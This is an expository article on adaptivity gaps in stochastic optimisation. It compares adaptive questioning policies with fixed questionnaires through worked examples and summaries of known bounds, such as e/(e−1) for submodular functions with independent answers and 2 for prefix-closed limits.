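# Adaptivity gaps: adaptive questioning compared with fixed questionnaires

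## What the adaptivity gap measures

The adaptivity gap measures how much a questioner can gain by choosing each question based on the answers so far, instead of settling every question in advance. The term comes from stochastic optimisation, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on chance. The gap is the value achieved by the best adaptive policy divided by the value achieved by the best fixed questionnaire, in the problem where that ratio is largest. A gap of 1 means that adapting never helps, while a gap of 2 means that it can at most double the value and that some problems come arbitrarily close to that limit.

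A doctor who orders a second test after reading the result of the first is questioning adaptively. A printed census form is a fixed questionnaire. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh (2009), in *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, point out that waiting for each result may be expensive and that measuring it accurately is sometimes impossible. The adaptivity gap measures how much a questioner gives up, in the worst case, by using a fixed questionnaire instead of adapting.

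### Questions, answers and policies

*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) gives a general framework for such problems. Its examples are sensors, marketing campaigns and medical tests, but its "items" and "states" can be read directly as questions and answers. There is a finite set of questions, each with a set of possible answers. A respondent is modeled as a complete list of the answers he or she would give to all the questions. The questioner does not know which list is the true one, but has a prior, which is a probability for every possible list, and updates those probabilities by conditioning on each answer.

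The prior also determines whether the answers are independent, meaning that one answer gives no information about another. Answers are correlated if they depend on a shared hidden state, such as one person's values.

The budget, k, is the number of questions the questioner may ask. A value function f(A, h) gives the value of asking the set of questions A when the respondent is h. It might count the topics covered or measure how much the answers reduce uncertainty about h.

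An adaptive policy is a rule that picks the next question from the answers so far. It can be drawn as a decision tree, with a question at each node and a branch for each answer. The value of a policy π is the average of f(E(π, h), h) over the prior, where E(π, h) denotes the questions that respondent h gets under π. With yes/no questions and a budget of k, a full tree has 2ᵏ − 1 nodes. For ten questions, that is 1,023 nodes to fill, compared with ten places in a fixed questionnaire.

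A fixed questionnaire, or non-adaptive policy, is a set of questions that the questioner chooses before seeing any answer. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh define it as a set without an order, since order makes no difference if the questioner asks every question. Order does matter for a fixed order with stopping, where the questioner commits to a sequence and uses the answers only to decide when to stop. Some papers call this non-adaptive too, so a theorem about non-adaptive policies may mean either one.

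Golovin and Krause distinguish two goals that recur throughout the subject. One is to get the most value from k questions. The other is to reach a target value for every respondent with the fewest questions on average.

### Four types of respondent

Suppose, for example, that respondents come in four equally likely types and that there are three yes/no questions. Types 1 and 2 answer yes to Q0, and types 3 and 4 answer no. Only type 1 answers yes to Q1, and only type 3 answers yes to Q2. The questioner wants to learn the respondent's type and may ask two questions.

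Entropy is the usual measure of uncertainty here. If the types have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, so four equally likely types have an entropy of 2 bits. A question's expected information gain is the expected drop in entropy from asking it.

An adaptive questioner starts with Q0. After a yes, only types 1 and 2 remain, and Q1 separates them. After a no, Q2 separates types 3 and 4. The questioner identifies every respondent and gains the full 2 bits.

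No fixed pair does as well. Q0 with Q1 identifies types 1 and 2 but leaves 3 and 4 mixed, because both answer no to Q1; the adaptive questioner would have asked them Q2 instead. Q0 with Q2 leaves 1 and 2 mixed, and Q1 with Q2 leaves 2 and 4 mixed. Under each pair, half of all respondents belong to the two mixed types, and one bit of uncertainty remains about each of them. The average gain is therefore 2 − ½ = 1.5 bits. A questioner who then has to name the type is always right for the separated half and right half the time for the rest, or 3 times in 4 overall.

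The instance gap is the ratio of the best adaptive policy's score to the best fixed policy's score on one particular problem, here 2/1.5 = 4/3. Scoring by the chance of naming the right type also gives 4/3, but only by coincidence. Scoring by the number of types ruled out gives 3/2.5 = 6/5, because the adaptive questioner always rules out three, while a fixed pair of questions rules out three for half of the respondents and two for the other half. The instance gap therefore depends on the scoring method as well as the questions.

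The second goal is to identify the type with certainty. The adaptive questioner needs two questions for every type. A fixed questionnaire needs all three, because any fixed pair leaves two types indistinguishable. Since fewer questions are better, the ratio for this goal divides the fixed questionnaire's number of questions by the adaptive questioner's, which keeps it at 1 or more. Here it is 3/2. Allowing the fixed questionnaire to stop early removes most of the difference. In the order Q1, Q0, Q2, it can stop after one question for type 1, after two for type 2, and after three for types 3 and 4. The average is 2.25 questions, and the ratio falls to 9/8.

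### Diminishing returns

Bounding the gap requires an assumption about the value function, and nearly all the common assumptions are forms of diminishing returns. The two basic properties concern sets of questions.

A function f is monotone if adding questions never lowers its value, so f(A) ≤ f(B) whenever A is contained in B. The number of topics that a questionnaire covers is monotone.

A function is submodular if a question adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. For A contained in B, and a question q outside B,

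f(A ∪ {q}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {q}) − f(B).

The number of topics covered is also submodular. For example, a question about rent adds the topic of housing to an empty questionnaire but no new topic to one that already has a question about mortgages.

Golovin and Krause carried the idea over to policies. Write ψ for the answers so far and A for the questions that produced them. The expected gain of a further question q is

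Δ(q | ψ) = E[ f(A ∪ {q}, h) − f(A, h) | ψ ],

where the average runs over the respondents who fit the answers in ψ. The function is adaptive monotone if this gain is never negative. It is adaptive submodular if the gain never rises as answers come in: Δ(q | ψ) ≥ Δ(q | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains all the answers in ψ and perhaps more. The property depends on the prior as well as on f, so a function can have it under one prior and lose it under another.

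In the four-type example, the share of types ruled out is adaptive submodular. Q1 rules out 3/8 of the types on average if it comes first, 1/4 after a yes to Q0, and none after a no. Golovin and Krause prove that this share is adaptive submodular for any finite set of equally likely types, as long as the answers contain no errors.

Expected information gain, by contrast, is submodular as a set function in this example but not adaptive submodular. Q1 gives 0.81 bits on its own and an average of 0.5 bits after Q0. If the answer to Q0 is yes, two equally likely types remain and Q1 gives a full bit, more than it gave at the start. If the answer is no, Q1 gives nothing.

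Golovin and Krause overlooked a similar case. In the conference version of their paper, they claimed adaptive submodularity for a model of viral marketing, and they later retracted the claim with a counterexample. Suppose a firm gives a free product to one person, who is certain to win over a second, who is almost certain to win over a third. Giving the third person a free product then adds almost nothing. If the firm also gives one to the second person and sees that the second has failed to win over the third, giving one to the third adds a full customer.

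### The worst case over a class of problems

The adaptivity gap proper takes the worst instance gap over a whole class of problems. In the notation of Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, it is

sup over I of ADAPT(I) / NONADAPT(I),

where I runs over all instances, ADAPT(I) is the expected value of the best adaptive policy for I, and NONADAPT(I) is that of the best non-adaptive one. The supremum is the smallest number that no ratio in the class exceeds. It cannot fall below 1, because a fixed questionnaire is itself a decision tree, one with the same question on every branch at each level.

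One example can therefore prove only a lower bound on the gap, while an upper bound needs an argument that covers every instance in the class. Singla's lecture notes, *Stochastic Probing and Adaptivity Gaps using LPs* (2022), give an example in which a player may open two of three closed boxes and keep the better prize. The first box holds 24 with probability 1/2, the second holds 30 with probability 1/3, and both are otherwise empty. The third always holds 12. Any pair chosen in advance is worth 18 on average. A player who opens the first box, then opens the second if the first held a prize and the third if it was empty, gets 19 on average. The instance gap is 19/18, or about 1.06. Singla then proves that the ratio is at most 8 for all problems of this kind, with any number of boxes and any independent prizes. The notes add that a more careful analysis lowers this bound to e/(e−1), about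 1.58, which Asadpour and Nazerzadeh prove for a wider class.

Adapting also helps for a different reason with the boxes than with the four types. Opening the first box can change how useful the other boxes are to the player, since a player who already holds 24 has no use for a guaranteed 12. It gives no information about what the other boxes contain. With the four types, the first answer changes what the questioner believes about the later answers.

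Papers define the adaptivity gap in different ways, which can mislead a reader who compares their figures. Some invert the ratio. *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (Fujii and Sakaue, 2019) divides the fixed policy's value by the adaptive policy's, so its gaps lie between 0 and 1, and a small number means that adapting matters a lot. A bound of 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63 in this form is equivalent to e/(e−1) when the adaptive policy's value is on top. The paper also defines the gap for a single objective and a single prior, which makes it an instance gap. This usage is as old as the term. Vondrak defined the adaptivity gap "for a given instance" in a February 2005 seminar talk, *The Benefit of Adaptivity in Stochastic Optimization*, and then bounded it over all instances.

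### The stochastic knapsack

The problem behind the term is the stochastic knapsack problem, in which a packer has items of known value and uncertain size, and learns an item's size only by putting it in. An item that overflows the knapsack is worth nothing and ends the packing. A practical example is a machine with a deadline and a list of jobs whose running times nobody knows until they finish. According to Vondrak's doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorial and Stochastic Optimization* (2005), Brian Dean introduced the problem, and it was the first that he and his colleagues analysed by comparing adaptive with non-adaptive policies. Their 2004 conference paper showed that the gap is at most 7, and the thesis lowered the bound to 4. In the journal version, Dean and colleagues write that the notion did not seem to have received explicit attention before.

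They give a three-item example with a capacity of 1 and items of equal value. Item 1 has size 0.2 or 0.6, item 2 has size 0.8, and item 3 has size 0.4 or 0.9. Where an item has two possible sizes, they are equally likely. The best fixed order packs 1.5 items on average. An adaptive packer starts with item 1, follows it with item 2 if 0.8 of the space is left and with item 3 otherwise, and packs 1.75 on average, a ratio of 7/6. In another of their instances, the ratio comes arbitrarily close to 5/4. Non-adaptive here means that the order is fixed and the sizes determine only when the packing ends.

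The exact gap is still unknown. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, raised the lower bound from 1.25 to 1 + 1/e, about 1.37, and the upper bound remains 4. They also studied a harsher version in which an overflow forfeits everything already packed, where the gap lies between 2 and 8.47. Because one rule change can move the bounds this far, it is hard to interpret a quoted gap without knowing exactly which class of problems it covers.

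### Greedy ratios and adaptive complexity

People often confuse the adaptivity gap with the approximation ratio of a greedy policy. At each step, a greedy policy asks the question with the largest expected immediate gain, given the answers so far. Golovin and Krause prove that if the value function is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular, the greedy policy with k questions achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the value of the best adaptive policy with k questions. Both policies are adaptive, so the result limits how much value is lost by not looking ahead, but doesn't show how well a fixed questionnaire would do.

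A greedy strategy can get all of the benefit of adapting or none of it. In the four-type example, a greedy questioner who wants to rule out types begins with Q0 and identifies everybody, which a fixed pair of questions cannot do. With Singla's boxes, the first and third are tied for the best average prize. A greedy player who happens to open the third one first averages 18, the same as a fixed pair, and so gains nothing from adapting.

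The adaptivity gap is easy to confuse with the performance guarantee for the adaptive greedy policy because the two constants can be reciprocals. For independent answers, Asadpour and Nazerzadeh prove a gap of e/(e−1). In the same paper, they prove that the adaptive greedy policy achieves a fraction 1 − 1/e of the optimum when the only constraint is a budget of k questions.

The adaptivity gap compares the best adaptive and non-adaptive policies that exist, whether or not anyone can find them in a reasonable time. Constructing a policy can still give a bound on the gap. If a non-adaptive policy always achieves at least a quarter of the value of the best adaptive policy, then the gap is at most 4. Dean and colleagues proved their bound this way.

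Another benchmark is the offline optimum, the best result possible for a questioner who knows all the answers beforehand. *Discrete Stochastic Submodular Maximization* (Hellerstein, Kletenik and Lin, 2015) bounds the distance to it separately from the adaptivity gap. That distance can be very large. Dean and colleagues describe a knapsack problem with n items of equal value, each equally likely to have size zero or a size slightly larger than the whole knapsack. On average, the best adaptive packer fits at most one item, while a packer who knew the sizes beforehand would fit half of them.

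Despite its name, adaptive complexity is different from the adaptivity gap. Balkanski and Singer, in *The Adaptive Complexity of Maximizing a Submodular Function*, consider a computer that searches for the best set of k elements under a deterministic submodular function. The computer can evaluate the function on many sets in each round, but no evaluation can depend on the results of others in the same round. Adaptive complexity is the smallest number of rounds needed to get within a constant factor of the optimum. The greedy algorithm takes k rounds because each pick depends on the one before. Balkanski and Singer showed that a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of elements is enough to get close to 1/3 of the optimum, and that substantially fewer are not enough. Balkanski and Rubinstein (2018), in *An Exponential Speedup in Parallel Running Time for Submodular Maximization*,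 then improved the 1/3 to almost 1 − 1/e.

Balkanski and Singer count the time it takes to work out a good set, so their inclusion of survey design among the applications is easy to misread. A computer may need many rounds to produce a questionnaire that is completely fixed before anyone fills it in. For the respondent, the relevant count is the rounds of adaptivity, which is the number of batches in which a questioner sends out questions, choosing each batch after seeing the answers to the previous one.

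## Theorems for independent answers and a fixed number of questions

When answers are independent and questions have diminishing returns, a questioner limited to k questions can gain at most about 58% over the best fixed questionnaire by adapting. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh proved this bound and found problems that come arbitrarily close to it, so the adaptivity gap for this class is exactly e/(e−1), about 1.58. Some fixed questionnaire therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best adaptive policy's value.

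In their model, the answer to each question is a nonnegative number, such as 1 for a usable answer and 0 for a useless one. The value function is submodular and monotone, where monotone also means that a higher answer to a question is never worth less than a lower answer to the same question.

The theorem holds for a budget of k questions and, more generally, for any limit whose permitted sets of questions form a matroid. This means that every subset of a permitted set is permitted, and that if one permitted set is larger than another, some question from the larger set can be added to the smaller one to give another permitted set. The sets of at most k questions form a matroid, as do the sets with at most one question from each of several groups. The sets that fit within a time limit usually don't. In a 30-minute interview, one 30-minute question is a permitted set and so are two 15-minute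 questions, but neither short question can be added to the long one.

### An example that reaches 1.58

Suppose an interviewer wants a usable answer on as many of ten topics as possible. There are 100 questions on each topic, and each question independently has a one in ten chance of getting a usable answer. The interviewer may ask 100 questions in all. This is the ten-element case of Asadpour and Nazerzadeh's tight example, which they state in terms of random sets that cover the elements of a larger set.

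With a fixed questionnaire, an interviewer who asks j questions on a topic covers it with probability 1 − 0.9ʲ. Each extra question on a topic raises this probability by less than the one before, so the best plan spreads the questions evenly, ten per topic. Each topic then has a 65% chance of a usable answer, and the plan covers about 6.5 topics on average.

An adaptive interviewer stays on a topic until a usable answer comes, then moves to the next. Until all 10 topics are covered, each question has a 1/10 chance of covering a new one. The number of topics covered is therefore the smaller of 10 and Y, where Y is the number of successes in 100 independent trials with success rate 1/10. The average number covered is about 8.8. No policy can have a higher average, because no question has more than a 1/10 chance of covering a new topic. The instance gap is 1.35.

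Both interviewers would get ten usable answers on average if they asked all 100 questions. Under the fixed plan, about 3.5 of the ten are on topics that already have a usable answer. The adaptive interviewer never collects such duplicates and misses only about 1.2 topics on average, because bad luck sometimes uses up the questions before every topic has a usable answer.

The general version has m topics, m² questions on each, a success rate of 1/m and a total budget of m² questions. The fixed plan covers m(1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵐ) topics, which approaches (1 − 1/e)m as m grows. The adaptive interviewer falls short of all m topics by a number that grows in proportion to the square root of m, so the share of topics it misses approaches zero.

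| Topics | Questions asked | Fixed plan covers | Adaptive plan covers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 63.4 | 96.0 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 632 | 987 | 1.56 |

### Why the gap is never larger

The proof of the upper bound starts from the best adaptive policy and builds a fixed questionnaire that achieves at least 63% of the policy's value. The construction uses only the probability y_q that the policy asks question q, not the policy's full decision tree, which may be enormous. With a budget of k questions, these probabilities add up to at most k. In the interview example, the interviewer can take the topics and questions in random order and use any unused budget at the end, so that each of the 1,000 questions has a probability of 1/10 of being asked.

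Let f⁺(y) be the highest average value over all probability distributions on collections of answers in which question q appears with answer x with probability y_q · g_q(x), where g_q(x) is the chance that q gets the answer x. The adaptive policy produces one such distribution, so its value is at most f⁺(y).

This step uses independence. The policy chooses q before seeing its answer, and the earlier answers give no information about that answer, so each possible answer to q has its usual probability whenever the policy asks q.

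In the interview example, each question is asked and gets a usable answer with probability 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100. Each topic has 100 questions, so it gets one usable answer on average. The most favorable distribution would always give every topic exactly one usable answer, so f⁺(y) is 10. The best real policy averages 8.8.

Suppose the questioner ignores the answers and puts each question q on the list independently with probability y_q. Call the average value of this random list F(y). In the example it is 10 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 6.34. The central claim is that F(y) is always at least (1 − 1/e) · f⁺(y).

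To prove it, Asadpour and Nazerzadeh attach a Poisson clock, which rings at random moments, to each question. The clock for question q rings y_q times on average per unit of time, and all the clocks run for one unit. Whenever the clock for q rings, the process draws a fresh answer to q and keeps it if it is higher than all earlier ones. Let v(t) be the average value of the collected answers at time t.

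The clocks do no better than the coin flips. Take any level x, and let s be the probability that a single answer to q exceeds x. The collection contains an answer to q above x with probability y_q · s under the coin flips and 1 − e^(−y_q·s) under the clocks, and the second probability is never larger than the first. Since higher answers are never worth less, v(1) ≤ F(y).

The value also grows quickly. Suppose the process holds some collection of answers at time t. By diminishing returns, any other collection is worth at most the current value plus the separate gains from adding each of its answers to the current collection. Averaging over the distribution behind f⁺(y) shows that f⁺(y) is at most the current value plus the sum, over all questions, of y_q times the expected gain from q. That sum is exactly the rate at which the ringing clocks raise the value, so

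v′(t) ≥ f⁺(y) − v(t).

The value v(t) therefore grows at a rate of at least f⁺(y) − v(t). Solving this inequality from time 0 gives v(t) ≥ (1 − e^(−t)) · f⁺(y), so v(1) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · f⁺(y). In the interview example the inequality holds with equality, and v(1) is 6.32, just below the 6.34 from the coin flips.

The coin flips may still put more than k questions on the list. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh solve this problem with pipage rounding, a technique from Călinescu and colleagues. With a budget of k, the rounding takes two questions whose probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1 and shifts probability from one to the other, keeping the total the same. Because of diminishing returns, the average value is a convex function of the amount shifted, so shifting as far as possible in at least one direction doesn't lower it. One of the two questions then has a probability of 0 or 1. Repeating this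 leaves a definite set of k questions worth at least F(y). In the example, the rounding can end with ten questions on each topic, which raises the value from 6.34 to 6.51.

The steps combine into a single chain:

best fixed ≥ F(y) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · f⁺(y) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · best adaptive.

The proof shows that a good fixed questionnaire exists, but computing y requires knowing the best adaptive policy. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh therefore give an algorithm that starts with every probability at 0 and raises them in small steps, each time favoring the permitted set with the largest estimated gains. It runs in polynomial time and finds a fixed questionnaire that is guaranteed to achieve a share of the adaptive value as close to 63% as the user likes. They also show that the gap stays the same if the questioner may repeat a question and count the best answer.

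### Sampling a path through the decision tree

Some limits restrict the order of the questions as well as which questions can be asked together. For example, a follow-up question may make sense only after the question it follows. Gupta, Nagarajan and Singla (2016), in *Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing*, give the example of a robot that collects items at different locations and can travel only a certain distance each day. They study prefix-closed limits, under which any initial part of a permitted sequence is also permitted. The geometric method of the previous proof does not work for many of these limits, including the robot's, so they use the decision tree directly.

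In their method, the questioner draws a pretend answer to every question from the known probabilities, uses these answers to follow a path down the best adaptive policy's tree, and then asks the real respondent every question on that path, whatever the real answers are. The resulting list is a fixed questionnaire because the questioner settles it before hearing any real answer. It is permitted because the adaptive policy could have asked the same questions in the same order. At least one such list has a value no lower than the average over the pretend answers.

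In the interview example, the sampled path stays on each topic until the pretend answers include a usable one, so some topics get one question and others get 20 or more. A topic that the path finishes gets a real usable answer with probability 1/(2 − p), where p is the success rate. This probability is 53% at p = 1/10 and falls towards 50% as p shrinks. The best fixed plan reaches 63%, so path sampling loses some value here and could not yield a bound below 2.

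Because pretend and real answers differ, the adaptive policy and the fixed list hold different answers after a few questions, so the next question may be worth more to one than to the other. Gupta and colleagues deal with this in their proof by following the tree from one success to the next. If each question either succeeds or fails, the tree has a branch on which every question fails. The adaptive policy leaves this branch at its first success and collects the value of that question. The fixed list asks all the questions up to that point for real, and any of them may succeed. Gupta and colleagues prove that the fixed list collects, on average, at least half as much as the adaptive policy.

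To make the two sides comparable, the proof then gives the adaptive policy the fixed list's real answers as extra answers, which can only raise the adaptive value. It also stops the fixed list from later counting any value that overlaps with the adaptive policy's success, which can only lower the fixed value. For each unit that the fixed list collects, the adaptive policy now has at most two units from its own success and one from the extra answers. Repeating the argument on the rest of the tree gives a gap of at most 3.

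Bradac, Singla and Zuzic (2019), in *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing*, lowered the bound to 2 by taking one question at a time. Let I be the pretend answer to the first question and R the real one. Using the same two adjustments, they get

adaptive value ≤ E[ f(I) + f(R) + adaptive value of the rest ],

fixed value ≥ E[ f(R) + fixed value of the rest ],

where the rest is the subtree that follows I, and both sides measure its value as if they already had I and R. Since I and R have the same probabilities, f(I) and f(R) have the same average. The first question therefore contributes twice as much to the first line as to the second, and the same comparison applies to the shorter tree that remains. The factor of 2 comes from giving the adaptive side two tries at each question. The proof also works for questions with more than two answers.

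They show that the gap for prefix-closed limits is exactly 2, using an example that can be described as an interview. Topics are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. One usable answer on topic j is worth (1 − ε)ʲ, and further answers on the same topic add nothing. Each question has a small probability ε of getting a usable answer. After n questions on topic j, the interviewer may ask another on the same topic or move on to topic j + n. Each question asked on a topic therefore multiplies the value of answers on later topics by 1 − ε.

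If a fixed list spends n questions on the first topic, it earns 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ there and shrinks its future to (1 − ε)ⁿ of what it would have been. If N is the best fixed value, these two parts add up to 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − ε)ⁿ · N, which forces N = 1 whatever n is. An adaptive interviewer moves on at the first usable answer. That answer comes on question n with probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹, so the adaptive value A satisfies

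A = Σ ε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ · [1 + (1 − ε)ⁿ · A], summed over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The solution is A = 2 − ε. With ε = 0.1, adapting earns 1.9, while the best fixed list earns 1. The ratio approaches 2 as ε shrinks. This example has infinitely many topics, but Bradac and colleagues also give a finite version whose ratio comes as close to 2 as desired.

The bound of 2 also covers the 30-minute interview with questions of different known lengths. The same proof works for some values that depend on the size of numerical answers. *Submodular Norms with Applications To Online Facility Location and Stochastic Probing* (2023) uses it to prove a bound of 2 for submodular norms, which measure the overall size of a list of numbers and have diminishing returns. For symmetric norms, which don't depend on which question produced which number, the paper proves a bound proportional to log n, where n is the number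 of available questions.

### Questions that cost something

All these results assume that asking one more question never lowers the value. Charging for each question breaks that assumption, and Asadpour and Nazerzadeh show that the gap can then grow without limit.

In their example, the questioner needs a single usable answer, which is worth 1. Each question succeeds with probability p and costs c = −(1 − p) · ln(1 − p), which is slightly less than p. At p = 0.1 the cost is about 0.0948. The first question adds 0.1 on average, for an average profit of 0.0052. A second question on a fixed list is useful only if the first fails, so it adds 0.09 on average, which is less than it costs. The best fixed list therefore has one question.

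An adaptive questioner asks until a usable answer comes. That takes about ten questions on average and costs about 0.948, which leaves a profit of 0.052, ten times that of the fixed questionnaire. In general the ratio tends to 1/p as the supply of questions grows, so it is larger when successes are rarer. Both profits are small, however, so a large ratio can correspond to a small absolute difference. Because the questions are interchangeable, the whole benefit comes from knowing when to stop, and a fixed order with stopping would do just as well.

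Gupta and colleagues consider a milder kind of non-monotone value. An answer can be harmful in combination with others, but the questioner may leave out any answers at the end, a question that fails doesn't lower the value, and the value is never negative. If the value also has diminishing returns, the gap is at most 40. This bound is the product of factors of 4, 2 and 5, lost in separate steps of the proof. The factor of 4 comes from comparing the best selection of answers with one that keeps each answer independently with probability 1/2. They write that they didn't try to find the best constant.

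### Values without diminishing returns

Suppose an employer scores a candidate for each of W jobs by adding up points, and then uses the highest of the W totals. Such a maximum of additive scores is called an XOS function of width W. It need not have diminishing returns. For example, one question might give three points towards job A, and two others might give two points each towards job B. If the job A question is asked first, the second question adds nothing, but the third then adds one point because it brings job B's total to four.

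For monotone XOS values, Gupta and colleagues prove that the gap is at most of order log W under any prefix-closed limit. If a single question accounts for a large share of the adaptive value, a fixed list containing that question suffices. Otherwise, no single answer can change the totals much, so each total along a random path through the tree stays close to its average. A factor of about log W comes from requiring all W totals to stay close at once. They also construct problems with a gap of order log W / log log W, so the bound is nearly the best possible.

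Subadditive values form a wider class, in which two sets of questions together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. Gupta and colleagues conjectured that the gap for this class is at most some power of log n. Their XOS bound doesn't prove this, because an XOS function may need exponentially many scores, and log W can then be as large as n. They also give a monotone value function, taking only the values 0 and 1, whose gap is exponential in n even when the only limit is a budget of k questions, so monotonicity alone is not enough for the conjectured bound.

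Bradac and colleagues study values that come from matching. Their example is kidney exchange, where a planner has a limited budget for testing whether pairs are compatible and wants to match as many as possible. A test is worth more if it completes a set of compatible pairs, so diminishing returns can fail. They prove that the gap for matching is at most 4 when all pairs count equally. This follows from a bound of 2k for k-extendible systems, a broader class in which accepting one item never forces out more than k others. Matching is the case k = 2. The gap for the whole class is at least k, so it must grow with k.

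### Limits on which answers count together

The conjecture can also be stated with two limits, one on which questions the questioner may ask and one on which answers may count together. Both are downward-closed, meaning that any subset of a permitted set is also permitted. The second limit turns even a simple sum of answers into an XOS function, with one additive score for each permitted combination.

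Rubinstein and Singla (2026) report in *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* that Li, Lu and Zhang recently proved a bound for this problem that is a power of log n. If each answer is worth either 0 or 1, the gap is of order log n, up to factors of log log n. For answers with many possible values, the best upper bound was of order log² n, and it was unclear whether the gap could be that large until Rubinstein and Singla constructed problems where it is, again up to factors of log log n.

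The construction is a large tree with L levels, where L is about log n / log log n. Items on higher levels have higher values, but lower levels have more items, so each level has about the same total value. Each item is worth its value with probability only 1/L², and otherwise it is worth nothing. The questioner may ask about the items along one path from top to bottom and on the side branches next to it, but only items along a single path may count together.

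An adaptive questioner starts at the top, asks about all of the roughly L² branches ahead, and follows one that is worth something. There is a constant chance that at least one is. Repeating this at every level collects a constant share of each, for a total proportional to L. A fixed list has to commit to one path in advance, and each item on it has only a 1/L² chance of being worth anything. The list's side branches could help if they lined up along another path, but Rubinstein and Singla use error-correcting codes to keep the overlap between paths small. The fixed list therefore collects at most about 1/L of one level and 1/L² of each of the others, or about 1/L in total, so the ratio is about L².

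The order of the questions matters here because the adaptive questioner settles the few high-value choices first and then adjusts the many small ones to them. With diminishing returns, however, the gap is at most 2, even with an irregular limit on which questions the questioner may ask. The growth with n in this case comes from the limit on which answers count together.

### Rare answers

Hellerstein and colleagues prove a bound that depends on the probabilities of the answers. For yes/no questions, monotone submodular values and any limit on the questions that doesn't depend on the answers, the gap is at most 1/τ, where τ is the smallest probability of any answer to any question. The bound is 2 if every answer is equally likely, and 100 if the least likely answer has a probability of 1%.

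Their proof collapses the decision tree from the bottom up. Each step takes a question whose yes and no branches are already fixed lists and replaces one list with the other, whichever replacement loses less value. The loss is at most 1 − τ times the value that the question itself contributes, so the single list left at the end keeps at least a fraction τ of the tree's original value.

Since τ is at most 1/2 for yes/no questions, 1/τ is at least 2, so the bound of Bradac and colleagues is at least as strong wherever both bounds apply. But their proof combines a pretend answer and a real answer to the same question, so the value function must make sense for a question that has both. Hellerstein and colleagues need values only for collections with one answer per question. They also drop Asadpour and Nazerzadeh's condition that higher answers are worth at least as much as lower ones, which is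 awkward for a question such as whether someone rents or owns a home, where neither answer is higher.

Hellerstein and colleagues prove that, for covering topics with a budget of k questions, a fixed questionnaire can achieve at least 1 − 1/e of the best adaptive value. Each answer may cover its own set of topics, the answers need no ranking, and the bound holds however rare some answers are.

### What independence means for a questionnaire

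If answers are independent, learning a respondent's view on rent control doesn't change the probability of any view on taxes. As with Singla's boxes, the only reason to change the plan is that earlier answers have changed the value of the remaining questions.

If the value is a sum over the questions, adapting gains nothing and the gap is 1, because each question has the same expected value whatever came before it. The gap is also 1 when the questioner wants to predict the respondent's complete list of answers and measures progress by entropy, because the entropies of independent answers add up.

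Independence is more plausible when each question goes to a different person. Gupta and colleagues describe a marketer who has a list of email addresses, some no longer in use, and can contact only a limited number of them. Learning whether one address is active may tell them little about the others, but once they find an active address for someone, a second address for the same person may not be worth trying.

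Surveys ask one person several questions about their values on the assumption that the answers reflect something shared, so those answers can't be treated as independent. Statistical models of tests and surveys often assume that answers are independent once the respondent's hidden trait is known, but these theorems need answers to be independent for a questioner who doesn't yet know the trait. The four-type example therefore falls outside the theorem, even though its instance gap of 4/3 is below 1.58. Without independence, the gap has no upper limit, as Asadpour and Nazerzadeh show.

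## Theorems for asking until a target is reached

If a questioner has to keep asking until the answers reach a target, the gap can grow with the size of the target, even if the answers are independent and the questions have diminishing returns. With a budget of k questions, a fixed questionnaire that covers most of the topics gets most of the value, and the gap is at most 1.58. But a questioner with a target has to reach it in full, and covering the last topic may take more questions than covering all the others together.

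### Twenty topics

Suppose an interviewer has to cover 20 topics and has 21 questions to choose from. The opening question invites the respondent to talk freely and always covers all but one of the topics, with each topic equally likely to be left out. Each of the other 20 questions covers a different single topic.

An adaptive interviewer asks the opening question, sees which topic is missing and asks about it. That takes two questions every time.

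An interviewer with a fixed order and the option to stop also begins with the opening question, then asks the topic questions until the missing topic comes up. That topic is equally likely to be in any of the 20 places, so the search takes 10.5 questions on average and the interview takes 11.5. Moving the opening question later in the order does not lower this average. An interviewer who must choose all the questions in advance needs 20, one for each topic. Tolerating some failures hardly helps, because even a 90% chance of covering everything takes 19 questions, the opening question and 18 topic questions.

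The ratio between the fixed order and the adaptive policy is 5.75 here. With n topics it is (n + 3)/4, or about 251 for 1,000 topics.

The answers in this example are independent, and the first answer shows only which of the other questions is still useful. If the interviewer can ask only two of the same 21 questions, adapting helps very little. The adaptive interviewer covers 20 topics, and a fixed pair covers 19.05 on average.

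The example belongs to stochastic set cover, in which each item covers a random part of a fixed list and the goal is to cover the whole list at the lowest expected cost. Vondrák used a version with a free first item to prove that the gap can be d/2 for a list of d topics. *Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity* (Agarwal, Assadi and Khanna, 2018) credits this linear lower bound to Goemans and Vondrák.

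Vondrak also proved an upper bound of d². His proof starts with a single topic, where adapting gains nothing because the questioner continues only if every question so far has failed. Each step therefore has only one possible history, and a fixed order can allow for it. The best order for one topic sorts the questions by cost divided by chance of success, lowest first. Vondrak merges the d topics' orders into one by always taking the next question from the order whose total cost, including that question, would be lowest. By the time the merged order covers a given topic, it has cost at most d times what that topic's own order would have cost. Summing over all d topics gives d².

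The gap shrinks if the questioner can repeat an item and get a fresh random result each time. In the 20-topic example, an interviewer can keep repeating the opening question. Each repeat has a 95% chance of covering the missing topic, so this fixed sequence takes 2.05 questions on average, compared with 2 for the adaptive interviewer. Fresh results are plausible if each repeat goes to a new person from the same group, but less so if one person hears the same question twice.

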